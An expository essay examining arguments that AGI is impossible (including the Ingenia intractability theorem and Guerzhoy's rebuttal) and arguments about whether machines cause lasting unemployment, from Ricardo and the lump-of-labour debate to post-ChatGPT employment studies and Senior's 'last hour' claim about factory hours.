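Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a broader conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), that AGI is impossible. They describe the mind as the product of a complex system, like the weather or an economy. The parts of such a system keep changing how they affect each other, energy keeps flowing through it, and its past behaviour is a poor guide to its future. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI would need a mathematical model of this system that is accurate enough and can run on a computer, and that nobody can write one.

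Even if they are right about prediction, their conclusion doesn't follow. No forecaster can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but a climate model can generate a year of realistic Parisian weather. In the same way, a machine can hold a sensible conversation without predicting exactly what any particular person would say. Nor does anyone need to write equations for a brain, because developers can train a network on what people write without modelling how they came to write it. Dreyfus similarly assumed that a chess machine must evaluate positions roughly as a person does.

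In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith had made a claim that is easier to check. They argued that for mathematical reasons nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, and that machine learning would help only in very restricted settings. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. This doesn't strictly refute the claim, because a five-minute chat doesn't test dialogue in its full generality. But the judges could talk about whatever they liked, so the setting wasn't very restricted.

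### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a formal proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

The theorem concerns Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works in ideal conditions. She has perfect data about what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The theorem also assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists, and she only has to find one.

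The formal version of her problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- A situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and a behaviour *b* is another string, chosen from a finite set *B*.
- For each situation, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like.
- Dr. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situations and behaviours as she likes from a distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each pair.
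- She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every fraction of the form 1/*n*ᵈ. With yes-or-no behaviours and situations 1,000 bits long, a margin of 1/*n* means being right 50.1 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method likewise needs only a small but non-negligible chance of success.

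This is a very low bar, but according to the theorem, no tractable method can meet it. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proof works by reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be hard. Its input is a size limit *k* and samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The task is to determine whether some efficient program within the size limit always predicts *y* from *x*, or whether no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

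Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, on the usual assumption that certain hard problems can't be solved quickly, even by algorithms that make random choices. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists widely believe assumptions of this kind but haven't proved them. An example shows how perfect prediction can be hard to tell from chance. Suppose a good cipher with a secret key produces each *y* from its *x*. A short program that contains the key predicts every bit, but the bits look random to anyone without the key.

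Now suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human-like behaviour in it, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method many times, getting a candidate program each time.
3. Test every candidate on fresh samples and keep the one that is right most often.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

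If a perfect program exists, each run of the method has some probability of finding a program that beats chance, so with enough runs it almost certainly will. If no program can do noticeably better than chance, nothing it finds will pass the test. With a success rate of one in 1,000 and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, about 4,600 runs and 25 million test samples per candidate are enough. These numbers are large, but they grow only as powers of *n*. Dr. Ingenia could then quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so her learning method can't exist.

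Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that existing AI systems fail even the theorem's low standard, and that models of single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception fail it too. They argue that building a mind in pieces won't help, because anyone who could make the pieces and join them quickly would have a fast method for making the whole.

The first of these conclusions is hard to believe. The next word in a text is a piece of human behaviour. GPT-2 chose from about 50,000 words and word fragments, so a random pick would be right about once in 50,000 tries, and its best guess was right thousands of times as often. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to apparent successes in general that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", and they cite studies in which stricter tests exposed differences from people. But a model can differ from people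 in many ways and still match them far more often than chance, which is all the theorem requires.

### Sorting images by brightness

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to a change in the meaning of *D*, which is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description but any distribution that a fast program could sample from in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method might learn very well from human behaviour and fail completely on data from a cipher.

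The proof also implies something false. Nothing in it depends on the data being about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, would lead to the conclusion that no tractable method can learn to classify them. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that did. Its top five guesses included the right category, out of 1,000, about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guesses.

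A determined defender could say that ImageNet is intractable in principle and the engineers were lucky, so Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly tractable. The task is to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A learner sees black-and-white images of 10,000 pixels each, labeled "dark" or "bright", and has to label new ones. It can calculate the average brightness of each example and place a cut-off halfway between the brightest "dark" image and the darkest "bright" one. It will mislabel a new image only if that image's average falls between the averages of those two.

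Suppose the learner has seen 999 images and is now shown a 1,000th. It can misclassify the new image only if that image is the brightest of all the dark ones or the darkest of all the bright ones. At most two of the 1,000 images fit that description, and the new image is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the learner is right at least 99.8 per cent of the time. The rule requires only some addition and a comparison, and even a single-layer perceptron could represent it by giving every pixel the same weight.

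Applying the Ingenia proof to this learner means treating each *x* in Perfect-vs-Chance as an image and each *y* as its brightness label, running the learner, testing its output, and answering according to the result. If this worked, it would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the learner couldn't exist. But it does exist, so the argument must contain an error.

The mistake is treating *y* as a brightness label. In a case of Perfect-vs-Chance, *y* might come from a cipher and have nothing to do with brightness. The learner would then do about as well as a coin toss, and the procedure would wrongly output that no perfect program exists, although a short program containing the key is perfect. The procedure therefore doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction. For the same reason, the argument doesn't rule out a method for learning human behaviour.

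Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn from *every* distribution that a fast program could generate. This is a worst-case result, and Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently from examples. The theorem doesn't establish that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. It also doesn't give the learning time for any particular *n*, only how that time grows as *n* increases without limit.

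Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. Guerzhoy agrees that these conditions make the problem easier. But Dr. Ingenia's method must also work on arbitrary distributions, which may make the problem much harder, and nobody has shown that the easier conditions outweigh this requirement.

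### What a repair would need

The distributions in the theorem aren't entirely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate them. This restriction excludes very little, although according to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij's comments on social media both imply that it matters. A fast program can generate endless pages of gibberish or encrypted text, while human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess.

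A better defence is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour must include some examples that are impossible to learn from. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since their working memory is small. They use pen and paper for long calculations, and a calculation is easier to learn if the data include the written steps. Learning can become impossible if the data leave out something essential. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key used only once. But another person couldn't predict them either, so failing to do so hardly makes a machine less human-like.

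A valid proof would therefore need a mathematical definition of human behaviour and an argument that it is hard to learn even for a machine with well-chosen inductive biases. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour is too hard to learn, not that it is easy.

Children are another problem for the theorem's wider interpretation, because they come to behave like people after a few years of experience. They inherit a lot of helpful structure, but the theorem is supposed to cover every possible method, however much knowledge is built into it. If it showed that no tractable process could learn human-like behaviour, it would also imply that children can't learn it.

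Guerzhoy makes a similar argument about the origin of our species. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so anyone who thinks no physical process could do this tractably must believe either that the notoriously hard problems have fast solutions or that an exponentially unlikely event happened here. This counts against the paper's broad claim that making human-level minds is intractable. It has less force against the narrower claim about learning from recorded behaviour, because evolution didn't produce minds that way.

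Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by van Rooij and Guest that came out after the original, still cites the theorem as grounds for thinking that AI systems can't reliably approximate human cognition.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argued against companies that call AGI inevitable, and this part of their argument is stronger. We can know that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if we have a method that will find its target in a realistic time, and they point out that nobody has shown they have one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

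## Machines and jobs

For two centuries people have argued from first principles about what must happen to workers when machines take over their work. Some argue that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so machines that do some of it must leave people unemployed. Opponents reply that the amount of work isn't fixed, and economists call the belief in a fixed amount the lump of labour fallacy. Many people have concluded from this reply that machines can't cause lasting unemployment. Both conclusions would be wrong if machines sometimes cause lasting unemployment and sometimes don't.

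American history refutes the argument from fixed work. In 1900 about four in ten American workers worked on farms, and now fewer than two in a hundred do. If the amount of work were fixed, tractors and harvesters would have left more than a third of the workforce idle. Instead, the number of Americans with jobs rose from under 30 million to about 160 million.

The opposing argument has a much better record, but that record is evidence only about the machines people have built so far, and the argument is supposed to apply to every machine.

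### Say's law and the displaced worker

The claim that displaced workers always find other work rests on Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who set it out in 1803. Whatever people sell brings them an income of the same value, and they want that income in order to buy things. Producing goods therefore creates the demand for goods, and an economy can't produce too much of everything at once. Applied to machines, the reasoning runs like this:

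1. A machine saves a stocking-maker £100 in wages.
2. The stocking-maker keeps the £100 as profit, or competition passes it on to customers as lower prices.
3. Whoever ends up with the £100 spends or invests it.
4. Producing what they buy employs as many people as the machine displaced.

In 1917 the American labour economist Robert Hoxie summarized this as "Supply is demand", in a passage reprinted in *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017). Hoxie accepted it for society as a whole in the long run, "if there is any such thing", but thought it had little bearing on particular groups of workers. A 50-year-old weaver, for example, gains nothing from a new job that goes to someone else's son in another town.

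Step 3 can fail even for society as a whole, because people sometimes hold on to their money. John Maynard Keynes made this central to his case against Say's law in 1936, three years after a collapse in spending had left about a quarter of American workers unemployed. Machines had little to do with that slump, and governments can often counter a slump by spending more. The problem with step 4 is more serious for anyone worried about machines, because not all the money spent on goods goes to workers.

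### Ricardo's machine

The English economist David Ricardo believed for years that machinery benefited every class and that its only drawback was the trouble of moving people between trades. He withdrew that opinion in 1821 in a new chapter, "On Machinery", added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Ricardo first explained why he had held his earlier view. If new machinery let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. Ricardo had assumed that the capital that had employed them would still exist, and that its owners would use it to hire them in another trade, since people's desire for comforts had no limit.

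To show the mistake, he imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessities, which the workers receive as wages. Each year the workers produce £15,000 worth of necessities, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. Then one year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine.

| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
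|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The capitalist is as rich as before, with £7,000 in buildings and tools, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in necessities. But £5,500 pays for only 423 of every 1,000 workers at the old wage, so 577 lose their jobs. Using the machine, the remaining workers produce just enough to cover their own wages and the usual £2,000 profit, and this can continue year after year. The capitalist may well prefer it, because the same profit buys more if the machine has made goods cheaper.

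This doesn't violate Say's law, since somebody buys everything the workers produce. Ricardo had earlier tacitly assumed that capital released from one job is available to pay wages in another. Here the capital still exists, but it has been turned into a machine, which can't be paid out as wages.

The example also rests on two questionable premises. It assumes that wages come out of a stock set aside in advance, an idea later known as the wages-fund doctrine, and that the wage stays constant. If workers accepted 42 per cent of their old pay, £5,500 would be enough to employ all of them. But Ricardo thought wages tended towards what workers needed to live on, so a cut that large would hardly have helped them.

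Ricardo claimed only that machinery may reduce a country's total output and the demand for labour. He expected cheaper goods to make saving easier, and the extra savings to employ people again. He wrote that in practice inventions arrive gradually and are mostly paid for with new savings, not money already paying wages. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. But one possible case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

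In two of his other examples, the demand for labour can fall even if total output doesn't. A landlord who spends his income on servants employs more people than one who spends it on fine clothes and furniture, so the demand for labour depends on what the rich choose to buy. A farmer who employs a hundred men may get a better return by giving horses the food that supports fifty of them. Unless the farm's income rises enough to employ the men as well as the horses, some of the men become redundant.

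Britain's experience partly supports both sides. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by about 12 per cent. Wages grew much faster later in the nineteenth century. Most displaced workers' grandchildren benefited from machinery, but those later gains did little to help a handloom weaver in 1820.

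### Who believes in a lump of labour

The phrase comes from an 1891 article by David Frederick Schloss, "Why Working-Men Dislike Piece-Work". Schloss was trying to explain why some workers paid by the item deliberately produced less than they could. He attributed to them the theory that there is "a certain fixed amount of work to be done" (quoted in Sandwichman, 2017, *If There Is Any Such Thing*). On this theory, a man who works too hard takes another man's share.

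Tom Walker, who writes as Sandwichman, has spent decades studying the history of the phrase. His post *As Common as Ditchwater* traces "lump o' labour" back to John Mills's 1843 novel *The Stage Coach*, where it just means a quantity of effort, and describes the theory as Schloss's invention. Sandwichman (2016) notes that Schloss thought workers had legitimate complaints about employers who forced up the pace, and objected only to the idea that holding back effort would help workers as a whole.

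Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, argues that the charge of a lump-of-labor fallacy is of doubtful authenticity and that economists' explanations of it contradict each other. Economists use the charge most often against proposals for a shorter working week, attributing to supporters a belief they need not hold. The habit is strong enough that Tito Boeri and his co-authors opened a 2017 paper by calling economists "active militants" against the lump-of-labor concept, a line that *The Nastiest Motives of Nasty People* (2018) quotes.

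The charge of assuming a fixed amount of work also appears in discussions of machines. *This Just In!* (2014) reproduces a Politico newsletter that used "lump of labor" to name the view that machines mean fewer jobs. But Ricardo, who thought machines could mean fewer jobs, did not assume a fixed amount of work, since the amount shrinks in his main example.

Walker has also found an economist who defended something close to a fixed amount of work. According to *‘A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed’*, the Scottish church leader Thomas Chalmers wrote in 1808 that there is "a certain quantity of work to be done". But Chalmers hedged by saying that this quantity can't generally grow *much* merely because labour is offered more cheaply. That is a claim about how employers respond to wages, and it might be true in some trades.

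The belief can also be sensible on a small scale. If three ships are due at a dock this week, dockers who unload them twice as fast will get half as many hours. They are mistaken only if they assume the same is true of a whole economy over decades.

### What the refutation leaves open

The premise that there is a fixed amount of work is plainly false for whole economies. This doesn't prove that machines can't cause lasting unemployment, because a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails.

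The number of jobs is total output divided by output per worker. In an economy where 1,000 people make 10 units each, total output is 10,000 units. If machines double output per worker and total output stays the same, only 500 jobs are left, as the fixed-work argument predicts. If total output rises to 20,000, all 1,000 people keep their jobs. But if it rises to 15,000, 250 people are out of work even though output has grown by half. To rule out unemployment, someone has to show that total output will grow at least as fast as output per worker, not just that it can grow.

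American farming lost most of its jobs even though its output grew, because labour productivity grew faster. Farms now produce nearly three times as much as they did in 1948, with about a quarter of the labour.

The workers who left the farms found other jobs because other industries expanded and needed people. The usual reassurance about jobs assumes that when people want more goods and services, producing them will take human work. That was a safe assumption about tractors, which can't teach children or keep accounts. But even if human wants are unlimited, a machine that could do nearly everything could satisfy the new wants too.

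### Comparative advantage and the price of a machine-hour

Ricardo is also famous for a better argument for optimism, which comes from the theory of trade. People gain by trading with someone who is better at everything, as long as that person isn't better by the same factor at everything. Economists say each side then has a comparative advantage in something.

Here is an example with a person and a machine.

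| In one hour | Reports written | or meals cooked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine writes reports a hundred times as fast as the person and cooks ten times as fast. Cooking a meal takes the machine as long as writing five reports, but takes the person only as long as writing half a report. Suppose there is one machine, and its owner wants ten meals and as many reports as possible in the next hour. Working alone, the machine spends half the hour cooking the ten meals and the other half writing 50 reports.

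If the owner buys the ten meals from the person for 20 reports, the machine can write for the full hour, and the owner ends up with ten meals and 80 reports. The person cooks for five hours and receives 20 reports instead of the five they could have written in that time. Both gain, and some such bargain would exist even if the machine were a million times as fast at both jobs, as long as the ratios differed.

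But the argument only compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show how life after the machine compares with life before it, or what the work will pay. To work out the pay, we need the price of the machine's time.

Let a machine-hour cost *c* and do the work of *k* human hours, and let *w* be the hourly wage. An employer can get the same work done for *c* by using the machine or for *kw* by hiring people. If *kw* is more than *c*, employers switch to machines, and they keep switching until

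*w* ≤ *c*/*k*

If anyone can rent the machine in the table for $10 an hour, a cook can't keep earning more than $1 an hour, because the machine does the work of ten cooks. A report-writer can't earn more than 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage correctly implies that a worker should cook rather than write reports, but if the rental price halves, so does the most a cook can earn.

A wage of $1 an hour is less grim than it looks if everything else gets cheaper too. Meals now cost 50 cents and reports 10 cents, so an hour's pay buys two meals, as many as the cook could have made alone, or ten reports instead of one. The danger is in things machines can't make more of, above all land. The cook needs somewhere to live and ingredients from a farm, and the owners of machines may want the same land for power stations and data centres. If they bid the rent of a room up to $20 a day, the cook can't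 pay it, even though the cook still gains from each trade. Refusing to trade wouldn't help, because growing food takes land too.

The limit applies only where the machine's work is a full substitute, so it does not cover jobs in which customers want a human being. *c* can also be high. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that computing power will stay scarce and that people will use it where it is most valuable. If a machine-hour could earn $10,000 designing drugs, nobody would rent one to cook for less, and the maximum wage for a cook would be $1,000 an hour. This is a good reply, but it is a forecast rather than a deduction, because it depends on how fast the supply of chips and electricity grows. Smith acknowledged that competition for energy could leave people worse off.

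### Horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel prize for work on how industries depend on each other, compared workers with horses. He thought human labour would lose its place as the most important factor of production, as horses had lost theirs on farms. Tractors had first reduced the role of horses and then ended it, a century after Ricardo wrote about a farmer replacing men with horses.

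The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. In principle, the argument from comparative advantage applied to them too. Horses were presumably less outclassed at some jobs than at others, and somebody would have found a use for them at a low enough price. But that price had to cover oats and a stable, and tractors pushed the value of a horse's work below that. The claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living therefore fails, because the same reasoning implies that the horses would have stayed in work.

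Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, replied to Leontief in 2015 that people differ from horses because they often want to deal with other people, can own machines and live on the income, and can vote. Others add that people can learn new trades, while a horse could do little except pull and carry.

Two of these differences, owning shares and voting for benefits, could protect people's incomes but not their jobs. The ability to learn new trades has saved displaced workers so far, but it would help much less against AGI, which by definition could learn the new trades too. The wish for human company is the best reply about jobs, but how many people it could employ, and at what wage, depends on tastes that nobody can work out in advance.

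### Models of work after AGI

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models what happens to wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. In the model, automation lowers wages by pushing people into fewer tasks, while the accumulation of machines and other capital raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, wages collapse when machines reach it, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

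Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that machines can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is *c*/*k* again, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

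Labour's share of income can approach zero without workers becoming poor. If the economy grows a thousandfold and labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent, total wages are ten times what they were. Neither model implies that people will be unable to find any work. But neither gives a reason why wages must stay high, or even adequate, once machines can do everything people do. The old claim that machines can't harm workers in the long run therefore fails as an a priori argument, even though its prediction has mostly come true.

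### Employment since ChatGPT

Generative AI, which can write text and code, reached the general public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence on what has happened to jobs since. It uses payroll records from ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks.

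Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. There was no general loss of jobs, so anyone who predicted mass unemployment within three years of ChatGPT was wrong. But that prediction was a forecast rather than an argument about what is possible. Today's AI can do only part of most jobs, so these figures are a poor test of what happens when machines can do all of them. Three and a half years is also too short to show whether any unemployment is lasting.

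Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap came from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

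It is harder to say whether AI caused this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed groups at firms with records going back to 2018, adjusting for other differences between the occupations. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
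| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with college education | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Statisticians usually treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error, and the last two estimates fall short. Education might be the real explanation, if graduates' jobs were in trouble for some other reason. But AI might also be harming graduates' jobs because it is good at the kind of written knowledge people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

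The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Employment fell in occupations where records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude show that people mostly hand it whole tasks. There was no similar pattern in occupations where people mostly use it as an assistant. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference. But employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

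Official American records show something similar. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, groups workers by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The paper describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which is slight evidence against AI as the cause, because few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, though.

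*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million American workers and identifies firms that adopted generative AI by their job advertisements for people to integrate it. Like the other two studies, it finds fewer people entering junior jobs. Tracking firms that actually adopted AI is better than rating occupations, but firms choose whether to adopt, and a firm that wants to cut costs might both buy AI and hire fewer juniors.

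*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports the same fall in hiring in France, with hardly any fall in jobs. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study covers more than 1,500 occupations, and the difference between exposed and unexposed ones shrinks with age. Among people aged 21 to 29, hires on permanent contracts were 28 per cent lower in March 2026 than in November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent lower in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The fall in the exposed occupations comes to about 75,000 hires a year.

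Endings of permanent contracts fell as well, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100. With changes the size of those in France, it would hire 72 and lose 77. Its workforce would shrink by only five people, or 0.5 per cent, but it would hire 28 fewer people. Such a small net change fits the Banque de France's finding that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. One would also expect fewer hires and departures in any labour market where people are nervous about leaving their jobs.

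Canadian studies have found little evidence that AI is reducing employment. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They caution that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that the pandemic recovery, population changes and trade tensions with the United States could have affected recent ones. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that hiring in Canada has fallen regardless of exposure, and that almost 90 per cent of firms that adopted AI saw no change in their employment. Statistics Canada has found little sign that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

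The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding work, while the rate at which people lost or left such jobs stayed about the same as in other occupations. That resembles the American and French pattern. But the bank measures the change from 2019, so part of the change may predate generative AI.

In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono (2026) estimated AI's effect on young workers in Norway and found a small negative effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. To check the timing, they repeated the calculation as if generative AI had arrived earlier. If AI had caused the decline, the false date should have produced a smaller effect or none, but for most age groups it produced a larger one. At least part of the apparent effect must therefore come from trends that were already under way. Iacono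 still sees signs that occupations exposed to AI may become harder for young people to enter, and told AlphaGalileo that it is "simply too early to tell".

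## Shorter hours and higher wages

Workers in nineteenth-century Britain campaigned for a shorter working day and formed unions to raise their pay. Some leading economists replied that simple arithmetic made both goals impossible.

### Senior's last hour

By 1837 the law limited anyone under 18 in a cotton mill to 69 hours a week, an average of 11½ hours a day over six days. Mills could hardly run without these workers, so in practice the limit covered adults too. Campaigners wanted a ten-hour day. Nassau Senior, a former professor of political economy at Oxford, toured the Manchester district that spring and reported to a government minister that a ten-hour law would be "utterly ruinous".

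Senior, in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837), imagined a manufacturer who invests £80,000 in a mill and its machinery and £20,000 in raw materials and wages. The mill produces £115,000 worth of goods a year. A day of 11½ hours has 23 half-hours, so each half-hour accounts for £5,000 of the year's output. Senior divided them up like this:

| Half-hours of the day | Goods produced in a year | What they pay for |
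|---|---|---|
| First 20 | £100,000 | Replacing the capital |
| 21st | £5,000 | Wear and ageing of the mill and machinery |
| Last 2 | £10,000 | Net profit |

If the mill closes an hour earlier, it loses the last £10,000 of goods, which is its whole net profit. If it closes an hour and a half earlier, it also can't pay for the wear on its machines.

The mistake is in the first row, where Senior let sales fall with the hours but left spending on materials and wages unchanged. A manufacturer does not have to replace an £80,000 mill every year. Senior wrote that the £20,000 for materials and wages turned into goods and back into money in a little over two months, so the manufacturer spends it about five times a year. The first 20 half-hours must therefore be paying for roughly £100,000 of cotton, coal and wages. But a mill that runs for less time uses less cotton and coal. It also pays less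 in wages, because almost all the workers were on piece rates, as Senior mentioned in a later letter.

| | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, Senior's method | 10½ hours, corrected | 10 hours, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 | £100,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £91,300 | £87,000 |
| Wear and ageing | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | nothing | £8,700 | £8,000 |

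Losing an hour costs the manufacturer about 13 per cent of the profit, and a ten-hour day costs about 20 per cent.

Senior came close to noticing this. He calculated that a 13-hour day would need another £2,600 for materials and wages, which is the right proportion of £20,000, but he subtracted nothing for a shorter day. He also forgot that the manufacturer would spend the £2,600 five times a year. A 13-hour day would add £15,000 to sales and £13,000 to costs, so profit would rise by about a fifth, whereas Senior thought it would more than double.

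More generally, let *P* be the profit and *F* the costs that stay the same however long the mill runs. If hours and output both fall by a fraction *h*, profit falls by the fraction

*h*(1 + *F*/*P*)

For a one-hour cut to wipe out the profit, *F* would have to be 10½ times *P*, or £105,000, which is everything the mill spends. Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, also point out that Senior's claim holds only if every cost is fixed. They examined the ledgers of the Ashworth brothers, mill owners who opposed the ten-hour law and had helped Senior. One of the Ashworths' mills had fixed costs of about £2,500 a year and a profit of about £2,700. Cutting its week from 69 hours to 60 would have reduced the profit by 25 per cent, which gave the Ashworths a good reason to dislike the law but would not have ruined them.

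Karl Marx ridiculed Senior thirty years later in *Capital Volume One*. He objected that a mill working shorter hours uses up less cotton and machinery, so the owner's savings offset his losses. He then redid the sum with his own theory, in which labour creates all new value. If wages, like profit, come to £10,000 a year, the workers spend half of the 11½ hours earning their wages and the other half producing the profit. Losing an hour shortens the second half from 5¾ hours to 4¾, so profit falls by 17 per cent.

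Even without Marx's theory, ordinary bookkeeping gives the same 17 per cent if the manufacturer keeps paying £10,000 in wages while the costs of materials and wear fall with the hours.

Marx claimed, unfairly, that none of Senior's opponents had explained the error. William Kenworthy, a Blackburn mill owner who supported shorter hours, had argued in 1842 that wear and tear would fall in proportion to working time. In 1844 the Spectator mocked the idea that "one particular hour's work is yielding pure profit".

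### What an hour produces

Senior also assumed that every hour produces the same amount, because he thought the machines did nearly all the work. He had seen girls standing with folded arms while they waited for threads to break. If the machines determine how much yarn is produced per hour, running them for one hour less reduces output by that amount.

But tired workers are slower to mend threads, and an owner can run the machines faster if the workers can keep up. To produce as much in 10½ hours as in 11½, a mill needs about 9.5 per cent more output per hour. Toms and Shepherd report that output did not fall when hours changed in experiments in Preston. American records suggest a smaller effect. *Productivity in Manufacturing and the Length of the Working Day*, which uses the 1880 census, finds that output was higher where working days were longer, but less than proportionally. This suggests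 that the last hour of the day produced less than an average hour.

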